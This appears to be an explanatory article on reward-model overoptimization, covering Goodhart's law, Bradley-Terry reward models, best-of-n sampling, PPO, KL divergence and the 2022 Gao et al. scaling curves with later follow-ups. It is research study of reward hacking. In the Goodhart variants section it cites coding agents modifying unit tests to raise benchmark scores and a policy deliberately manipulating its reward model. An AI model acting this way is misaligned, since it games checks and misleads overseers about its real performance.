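# Measuring Goodhart's Law: Scaling Curves for Reward-Model Overoptimization

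## Background: the saying, reward models and a scale for optimization

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it to exam results, hospital statistics and citation counts. It also describes a well-known problem in training language models. To improve a model's answers, developers often train a second model to score them, then adjust the first model until its answers score highly. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

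Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, fitted curves to this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The curves plot the quality of a model's answers against the amount of optimization used to produce them. Neither quantity has a standard unit, and most of the tools for measuring them were developed in the two years before the paper.

### Where the saying comes from

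In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). He was writing about the money supply. A central bank notices that some measure of money moves in step with spending, sets a target for that measure, and finds that the two no longer move together.

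Goodhart was probably not the first to have this idea. The American social scientist Donald Campbell had versions of it from 1969 on, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits him with noticing the problem before Goodhart, who came to it independently. Campbell thought that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will tamper with the number and distort the work it is meant to monitor. The blogger alexwlchan, in *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, says that Goodhart's law is about a measure's value, while Campbell's is about the pressure and corruption the measure causes. Goodhart's version carries over to machine learning more easily because a scoring model can't be bribed.

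Neither man wrote the sentence that people usually quote. Hoskin came close in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), with "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a paper on audit in British universities, cited Hoskin and wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI's 2022 paper opens with her wording. It is catchier than Goodhart's but leaves out his word "pressure". Unlike being a target, pressure comes in degrees, and one can try to measure it.

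### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model on such comparisons to give each answer a score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They found that people preferred summaries produced by optimizing against a reward model to those produced by optimizing against ROUGE, an older automatic metric that compares a summary with a human-written one.

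The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. Each answer i has a hidden strength p_i, always above zero, and the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If one writes each strength as p = e^r, where r is the answer's score, the same probability becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean even odds. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, one that leads by two points 88%, and one that leads by three 95%. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a project that taught the language model GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, describe their scores as Elo scores, after the rating system in chess.

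To build the reward model itself, developers take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer. For each pair of answers they compute the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is 0.31 if the answer that the judge chose leads by a point and 1.31 if it trails by a point. Training changes the model's parameters to bring the average loss down, and this pushes the scores of chosen answers up relative to those of rejected ones.

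The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave it unchanged, and the zero on the scale is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data, while Gao and colleagues set it at the average score of the base policy, the language model before any optimization against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, which here is a language model choosing words. A reward of 0.5 on one of the 2022 curves is therefore 0.5 above the starting model's average.

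Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose latest edition dates from September 2026, still describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. The rest of the training process has changed more. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert treats training on human preferences as a stage alongside this, used for style and other qualities that are hard to define.

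### True, gold and proxy reward

Suppose a man writes four paragraphs on a forum about locking himself out of his flat, and a friend asks a language model to summarize them in one sentence. The true reward is what the friend wants from that sentence, which is to learn what happened. It can't be measured directly, and human judgments, which come closest, vary between judges. In the 2020 summarization study, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of the comparisons both groups judged, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

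Gao and colleagues explain that a preference rate takes many labels to estimate accurately, that the differences between models are small, and that the estimate must be repeated at each point of each curve. They therefore freeze a large reward model and treat its score, called the gold reward, as the final judgment of quality. The proxy reward is the score from another reward model, usually a smaller one, trained on preference labels. Only the proxy reward is used in the optimization.

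In their 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models on summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary above the original about two times in three, while one with 6.7 billion parameters did so about one time in four. If the smaller model had supplied the proxy reward and the larger one the gold reward, an optimizer could have raised the proxy reward and lowered the gold reward by adding the question to a summary. Errors of this sort have persisted despite better training, and in 2026 Lambert still lists a bias towards length among the method's known problems.

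A drawback of this arrangement is that the gold reward is itself the output of a reward model, and so is another stand-in for the true reward. In an April 2022 post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI acknowledged that even human preferences can miss what people really care about, but set that problem aside to study a clean case. A curve of gold reward can therefore show how far the proxy strays from the gold reward, but showing how far the gold reward is from the true reward requires separate evidence from human judges.

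### Two ways to optimize against the proxy

The simplest way to raise the proxy reward is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n answers to the same prompt from the base policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Each reply takes about n times as much computation, and n is the only parameter to tune.

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead. The studies in this field mostly use proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The current model writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes the answers that did better than expected more probable and the others less so, while a built-in limit keeps each update small. After many rounds the model produces high-scoring answers at the first attempt. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

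reward = proxy reward − λ × log( π(y) / π_base(y) )

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y, π_base(y) is the base policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores can be trusted to some extent. According to Lambert, most implementations still had such a penalty in 2026.

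In 2021, Nakano and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning on their largest model. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the base policy's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the base policy's 58% of the time. The paper offers several explanations for the difference. Sixty-four attempts can visit many more websites than one, and reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by the base policy and by best-of-n sampling, which may have made it less reliable on answers produced by reinforcement learning.

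### KL divergence, and what it costs to pick the best of n

Researchers used KL divergence as a common scale for how much optimization each method had applied. It measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those of the base policy. For each answer drawn from the optimized model, they divide its probability under that model by its probability under the base policy, then take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many answers, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Many researchers call it a distance, though strictly it isn't one, because swapping the two models generally gives a different number.

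An example in OpenAI's post illustrates the unit. If one samples from the base policy until an answer falls in some chosen set, and keeps that answer, the KL divergence is −log q, where q is the set's probability under the base policy. Keeping only the best tenth of answers gives a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, and keeping only the best thousandth gives 6.9 nats.

Best-of-n sampling does something like keeping the top 1/n of answers, so a first guess at its cost is log n. The exact figure is a little lower, and a short calculation finds it. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. Under the base policy u is spread evenly. The highest of n such ranks is below u with probability uⁿ, since all n must be below it, and so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the factor by which selection has made an answer of rank u more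 probable. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the selected answers, and for those the average of log u is −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | log n | KL divergence (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The last column is the horizontal axis of the 2022 curves. Gao and colleagues took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its root behaves more like a distance.

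The KL divergence grows very slowly with n. Once n is large, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers, so going from 3.17 nats to 10 means drawing 60,000 answers per prompt instead of 64. OpenAI reported in April 2022 that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling therefore works well for light optimization but is impractical for heavy optimization. Gao and colleagues nevertheless went as far as n = 60,000 later that year, to test a curve they had fitted at smaller n.

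KL divergence is a good scale for optimization within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods. By the formula, WebGPT's best-of-64 answers were at most 3.17 nats from the base policy. Nakano and colleagues stopped the reinforcement learning of their largest model at about 12 nats, and people liked its answers less than the best-of-64 ones. Stiennon and colleagues had found in 2020 that PPO and best-of-n summaries were of similar quality at equal proxy reward, but that PPO had moved further from the base policy. A policy can also move in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward. For example, a model that began every reply with an odd greeting would increase its KL divergence without getting better or worse at the task. Gao and colleagues concluded in 2022 that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, and Lambert's 2026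 edition still notes that PPO typically produces far more of it than best-of-n sampling.

The formula is an upper bound, but it is not always exact. Stiennon and colleagues gave it in a footnote in 2020 as an exact result, and others repeated it. For instance, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) uses it to report 3.17 nats for a best-of-64 model. OpenAI's post added the condition that no single answer may have non-negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed why this condition matters in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, and the reward favors yes. However large n becomes, selection can at most make yes certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists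 the formula as an upper bound.

The correction hardly matters for long answers. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most probable answer. With n = 64 and δ at one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. At n = 1,000 the same δ allows an error of 2 nats, and δ would have to be about a thousand times smaller to make the bound negligible. Even the most probable paragraph of free text normally has a lower probability than that, so the formula is safe for the experiments behind the 2022 curves, but not for multiple-choice questions or one-word replies.

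### One batch of answers for every n

The values on the vertical axis are inefficient to estimate directly. To find the average gold reward of best-of-64 sampling, the direct method draws 64 answers, records the gold reward of the one with the highest proxy reward, and repeats. Each run uses 64 answers to produce one number, and those answers can't be reused for n = 63 or n = 65. Nakano and colleagues give a better estimator in an appendix to the WebGPT paper, and OpenAI's 2022 post explains the idea for a wider audience.

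Draw one batch of N answers and sort them by proxy reward from worst to best. Now consider every possible group of n answers from the batch. The answer at position i is the best of its group exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, and this happens in C(i−1, n−1) groups out of C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the gold rewards, in which the answer at position i has weight

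C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs. The worst answer ranks highest in none of them, the second-worst in one, the second-best in two and the best in three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. For n = 1 every answer has weight 1/4. For n = 3 the weights are 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4, and for n = 4 the best answer has all the weight.

Suppose the four answers, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, have gold rewards of 0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4. The estimated gold rewards for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then 0.55, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.40. The gold reward rises and then falls as n grows, which is overoptimization. Four answers to one prompt are too few to draw conclusions from, so in practice researchers average over many prompts, with N at least as large as the largest n they care about. The estimates are unbiased for every n, but they become noisier as n approaches N because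 they depend increasingly on the few answers with the highest proxy reward.

Nakano and colleagues built the estimator in 2021 to predict human preferences. In place of a gold reward, they used the score of a validation reward model trained on a separate part of the comparisons. The predictions matched human choices well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the predictions to be too high for much larger n, because the selected answers would also benefit from the validation model's errors. Gao and colleagues adopted the estimator and the KL formula in 2022 and used values of n nearly a thousand times larger.

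## The 2022 experiment and its two curves

Gao and colleagues released their paper on October 19, 2022, and a revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. They looked for a formula that gives the gold reward at any distance from the base policy. One formula fitted best-of-n sampling and another fitted reinforcement learning, each with two coefficients, alpha and beta.

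### A reward model in place of human judges

The experiment used the same setting as InstructGPT, the project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The prompts were instructions of many kinds. All the models, both those that wrote answers and those that scored them, belonged to the GPT-3 family. Each base policy had already been trained on example answers that people wrote for InstructGPT.

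Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Human judges would have been expensive. Estimating a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons, so a curve with 20 points would take 50,000. The study needed a new curve for each size of reward model, each amount of training data and each method of optimization.

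The gold reward model also produced the training data for the proxies. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, scored both with the gold reward model, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, using 90,000 to train the proxies and the rest to test them.

These labels contain no noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that leads by 0.1 should win about 52% of comparisons, but here it won every time. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, and the results were noisier. Human judges often disagree, so a human label carries less information than a noise-free one. The amounts of data in the 2022 results therefore probably understate how many human labels the same performance would take. The general shape of the results may not depend on this choice. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*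 (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained proxies on noise-free and noisy labels and found that one formula fitted both.

The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller ones but left them out because they did hardly better than guessing and did not fit the trend. In most experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

The largest proxy was half the size of the gold reward model and had the same architecture. Two such models can share mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so it would not show up as overoptimization in the experiment. In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues added a warning that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold reward model in size. Later experiments have mostly kept this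 setup but used a larger gold reward model. Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters and proxies with at most 4 billion. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a gold reward model with 32 billion parameters and proxies with at most 14 billion.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero, which let them compare proxy and gold scores directly. Suppose the base policy's answers average 3.1 under some proxy and −0.4 under the gold reward model. Subtracting 3.1 from every proxy score and adding 0.4 to every gold score makes both curves start at zero. Any gap that opens between them is the part of the apparent gain that is missing from the gold score.

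They also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one, which they later considered unnecessary but left in place. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the base policy's average.

The noise-free labels also put the proxy's scores on the wrong scale. When the better answer wins every comparison, however small its lead, the proxy learns to treat small differences as decisive. To correct this, Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring its implied win rates as close as possible to those implied by the gold scores. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so it cannot affect best-of-n sampling. They expected little or no effect on reinforcement learning either, because the training algorithm they used is insensitive to the overall scale of the reward. They made all these adjustments after the experiments had finished.

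An example from the paper's appendix shows the data before averaging. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy has 12 million parameters. For each n, the table describes the answer with the highest proxy reward among n attempts.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
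| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Things with holes are for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward rises throughout. The gold reward rises up to the sponge answer, falls sharply for the tornado, and then recovers. The regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions. The gold reward model also makes an error in the table, scoring the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

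### The best-of-n curve

For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward R at distance d from the base policy follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The expression in brackets is the gain per unit of distance, which starts at α and falls by β with every further unit. While d is small, the gold reward grows almost in proportion to it. Once βd is larger than α, the bracket is negative and the selected answers are worse on average than the base policy's.

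To find the peak, write the formula as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α / 2β

At that distance the bracket equals α/2, so the height of the peak is

R = α² / 4β

The curve is a parabola, so the gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, where the distance is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is four times its value there.

With the invented coefficients α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the curve peaks at a height of 0.675 when d = 1.5, which is a KL divergence of 2.25 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence at about n = 25, according to the formula for its KL divergence.

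| n | d | Gold reward (invented coefficients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.527 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 0.675 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.651 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.415 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.154 |

With these coefficients, best-of-4 sampling already reaches 78% of the peak gain, and a developer who overshoots to n = 64 loses very little. The loss becomes serious only at values of n that require more compute than most people would use.

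The paper's caption to a graph of predicted peak heights mistakenly gives the height as α/2β, and the same expression appears in the 2023 version by Gao and colleagues. By the derivation above, α/2β is the distance at which the peak occurs. In the invented example this distance is 1.5, more than twice the height, and the two are equal only if α is 2. The error does not affect the formula for the curve.

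Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying candidates on their data rather than deriving it from a theory. They settled on it using results up to n = 1,000, before the test at n = 60,000.

### The reinforcement learning curve

For reinforcement learning the fitted formula is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The bracket now falls by 0.69β each time the distance doubles, whereas under best-of-n sampling it falls by a fixed amount with each unit of distance. The gold reward therefore declines more gradually after its peak. In the best-of-n formula α is the slope at the start, but here it is the gold reward at a KL divergence of one nat, because the logarithm is zero at d = 1.

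The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The bracket at that distance is α − β(α/β − 1), which simplifies to β. The height of the peak is therefore β times its distance:

R = β · exp(α/β − 1)

The gold reward returns to zero when log d = α/β, at 2.72 times the peak's distance and about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

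With the invented coefficients α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, α/β is 2, so the gold reward peaks at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. The peak's height is 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82. The gold reward is 0.60 at d = 1, 0.78 at d = 2 and 0.59 at d = 5, and it returns to zero at d = 7.39, or about 55 nats.

This formula cannot be right very close to the base policy. As d shrinks towards zero, −log d grows without limit, so the curve leaves the origin with an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues pointed this out, but kept the formula because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient. They disclosed in the 2023 version that they chose the formula after seeing all the reinforcement learning data, although they then fitted its coefficients to part of the data and checked it against the rest. The evidence for this formula is therefore weaker than for the best-of-n formula,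 which they fixed before the decisive run. They still used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues then kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the size of the proxy. The coefficients changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so going from 3 million to 30 million parameters changes a coefficient by about as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion.

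Beta fell as the proxy reward model grew, in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, alpha hardly changed, so Gao and colleagues used a single alpha for all sizes and modeled the effect of size through beta alone. In the best-of-n fits, both coefficients varied with size.

A lower β makes a large difference under reinforcement learning, because the distance of the peak depends on it exponentially. If β in the invented example falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while α stays at 0.6, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to about 55 nats and its height rises from 0.82 to 1.48. The same cut in the best-of-n example moves the peak from d = 1.5 to d = 2.25 and raises it from 0.675 to 1.01. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimization before the gold reward starts to fall, and the gold reward reaches a higher peak. The trends in the coefficients can be used to predict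 the height of the peak for a given reward model size.

Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in beta as a sign that larger reward models are more robust when the policy produces unfamiliar answers. In 2026, Raychev and colleagues also found that size helps, using language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. These judges compare two stories and write a verdict, whereas the 2022 reward models output a score. When the judges gave only a verdict, larger judges trained policies that the gold judge rated higher, even when the judges were already larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. The pattern was less regular when the judges reasoned in writing first.

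The proxy reward was harder to describe than the gold reward. For best-of-n sampling, its curves look nearly straight in d but bend slightly, so the straight line that Gao and colleagues expected fit badly. The two formulas for the gold reward also fit the proxy reward roughly, with a much lower beta for best-of-n, but they consistently underestimated it when extended to greater distances. At large distances the proxy reward seems to grow roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between proxy and gold continues to widen after the gold reward has peaked.

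### More comparisons

To study the effect of data quantity, Gao and colleagues held the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons it learned from. For best-of-n sampling, they also tried every combination of proxy size and data size. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend, and the 2022 paper gives no formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026, in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

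Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing, regardless of size. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Policies optimized against these proxies gained little gold reward. Above about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

The proxies trained on small data sets needed more distinct comparisons, not just more training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold reward unchanged. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons takes the same number of steps, but it lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better gold reward.

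Oddly, the larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and they thought it might be an artifact of their setup. The figure of 2,000 is best treated as specific to this experiment, which used noise-free labels and GPT-3 models, and not as a rule for how many labels a developer should buy.

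They also hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons might hold up equally well under optimization, whether the loss came from more parameters or more data. A plot of held-out loss against the reward from best-of-1,000 sampling weakly supported this. If the hypothesis were true, a developer could judge from held-out loss alone how safe a reward model is to optimize against.

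The 2026 results of Raychev and colleagues make it doubtful that this would work across different types of reward model. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the less accurate judges, which gave only a verdict, reached a higher peak in the gold judge's ratings. The two types of judge were also trained differently, and accuracy differs from loss, so these results don't refute the narrower 2022 hypothesis about reward models of one type. They do show that a test on a fixed set of answers can rank reward models in the wrong order for training.

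### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger language model exploits a reward model's weaknesses sooner. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. If the larger policy exploited the weaknesses sooner, its gold reward would peak earlier, and developers would have to improve the reward model every time they improved the policy.

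The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less from optimization. But the gold rewards of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence from its starting point. Repeating the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

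One possible explanation, which the paper offers as a hypothesis, treats training on human feedback as a form of Bayesian updating. The base policy is the starting belief about what a good answer looks like, and the reward is the evidence. On this view, a larger policy starts from a better belief because it has learned more from the human demonstrations, but the evidence shifts that belief no more strongly than it would a smaller policy's.

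Gao and colleagues acknowledged that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend and that they might have missed patterns. In 2026, Raychev and colleagues tried four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their ranking of the two types of judge held for the larger policies, but there was an exception at the smallest size. They were comparing which judge trains better policies, so their results don't show whether larger policies overoptimize sooner.

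### Comparing the two methods

Reinforcement learning looks much slower than best-of-n sampling when measured by KL divergence, because its gold reward peaks and then declines at higher KL divergence. Doubling n in best-of-n sampling adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of training roughly quadruples it.

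Gao and colleagues attributed the difference to where each method searches. Best-of-n sampling chooses only among answers the base policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and the changes accumulate. In April 2022, OpenAI had already called best-of-n sampling the brute-force approach in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, and noted that it gains more reward per nat of KL divergence at small distances from the base policy.

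Readers asked why the study measured optimization with KL divergence, which isn't a true distance. Gao and colleagues replied that earlier work on reinforcement learning had done the same, that KL divergence sets a hard limit on how much a model's output probabilities can change, and that their purpose did not require a true distance.

The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, which is consistent with the 2020 summarization study. In the 2022 data, though, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. Later it overtook best-of-n sampling and peaked at a higher gold reward.

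Both methods optimize proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues suggested it as another possible metric for comparing them. However, it depends on the particular proxy and, as they had found, is hard to predict, while d can be calculated for best-of-n sampling without a reward model. The two methods have separate formulas partly because the horizontal axis is d. Aouad and colleagues reported in 2026 that a single square-root form fitted both best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which raises the probability of each answer according to its proxy reward. They did not test PPO, so their result does not show that the logarithm in the 2022 formula was unnecessary.

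### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all the reinforcement learning runs described so far. They tested the penalty in a separate experiment, where they varied only its strength and used a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each.

With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped moving at a smaller distance from the base policy. At any given distance, though, its gold reward was the same as that of a policy trained without a penalty, so a developer could have reached the same gold reward by removing the penalty and stopping training earlier. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance. This widened the gap between proxy and gold without improving the answers by the gold standard, so the other runs did not use a penalty.

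The equivalence with early stopping rests on gold curves that overlap on a graph. In a forum reply, Gao and colleagues wrote that the result was sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and that they were less confident in it than in their other results. They had seen it fail under some other settings but also recur in other environments.

Another reader argued that if two policies are equally far from the base policy and have the same gold reward but different proxy rewards, they must be different policies, so the penalty has changed what the model learned. The reader also argued that the gold rewards should no longer be equal once the proxy is large and well trained. Such a proxy would nearly match the gold reward model, so a policy with a higher proxy reward at a given distance would also have a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues were unsure, but guessed that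 a penalized run takes many more steps to cover the same distance and that the extra steps exploit the proxy in some further way. If so, the advantage in proxy reward might disappear with a sufficiently good reward model.

PPO limits the size of each update, which indirectly slows the policy's movement away from the base policy. In the 2022 runs, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did. Gao and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

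Later work suggests that the value of a penalty depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. In 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart* showed mathematically that when very large errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty lets the best policy achieve arbitrarily high true reward. When the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are less rare, some policies can obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward and still be no better than the base policy. Despite these doubts, developers have kept limiting the distance from the base policy. By September 2026, Aouad and colleagues had described a preset limit on KL divergence as the consensus recipe, and they treated how large to make it for a given amount of preference data as the open question.

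## What theory says about the rise and the fall

The two formulas fitted in 2022 describe how the gold reward rises and falls, but they came from trial and error on data and do not explain why. The rise now has a good explanation. A short proof shows that if gold rewards follow a normal distribution, the gain from optimization cannot grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence. The fall is harder to explain, because ordinary noise in the proxy flattens the curve but never turns it downward. Researchers have proposed several other causes, which predict differently shaped curves.

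### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, whose names later work has kept. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs because the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best one.

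In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In an example Gao and colleagues gave in 2022, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Causal Goodhart occurs when proxy and goal move together without one causing the other. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

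*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes adversarial Goodhart as the case where adversaries try to game the chosen proxy. With a language model, the adversary would be the policy itself, deliberately manipulating the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites reports of coding agents that modify unit tests to improve their benchmark scores.

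Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret their coefficients. They read α as a sign of regressional Goodhart. The proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, while the gold reward starts out along a shallower line, whose slope under best-of-n sampling is α. They interpreted the difference between the two slopes as the proxy gain that comes from selecting noise. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

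The 2022 paper contains no experiment that tests this interpretation. A test might add noise of known size to a proxy and check whether α changes while β stays the same. Gao and colleagues also expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart on their curves, so these categories would overlap in the data. And α can be read as a slope only in the best-of-n formula, not in the reinforcement learning one.

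### Why the gain grows with the square root of KL divergence

Suppose the gold rewards of the base policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An optimized policy may move at most K nats of KL divergence away from the base policy. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proved that its average gold reward can exceed μ by at most

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The proof starts from a general inequality. For any two probability distributions P and Q, and any function f of the outcome,

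E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f]

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. To see why, multiply the probability of each outcome under Q by e^f, then divide by E_Q[e^f] so that the probabilities again add up to one. The KL divergence from P to this new distribution works out to KL(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + log E_Q[e^f]. A KL divergence is never negative, and the inequality follows.

Now let P be the optimized policy and Q the base policy. Choose f = t(R − μ), where R is an answer's gold reward and t is any positive number. The left side becomes t times the gain. For a normal distribution, log E_Q[e^f] equals t²σ²/2. Therefore

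t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

and, dividing by t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the best bound uses the t that minimizes the right side. The derivative of the right side, −K/t² + σ²/2, is zero at t = √(2K)/σ. There, each of the two terms equals σ√(K/2), so the bound is σ√(2K).

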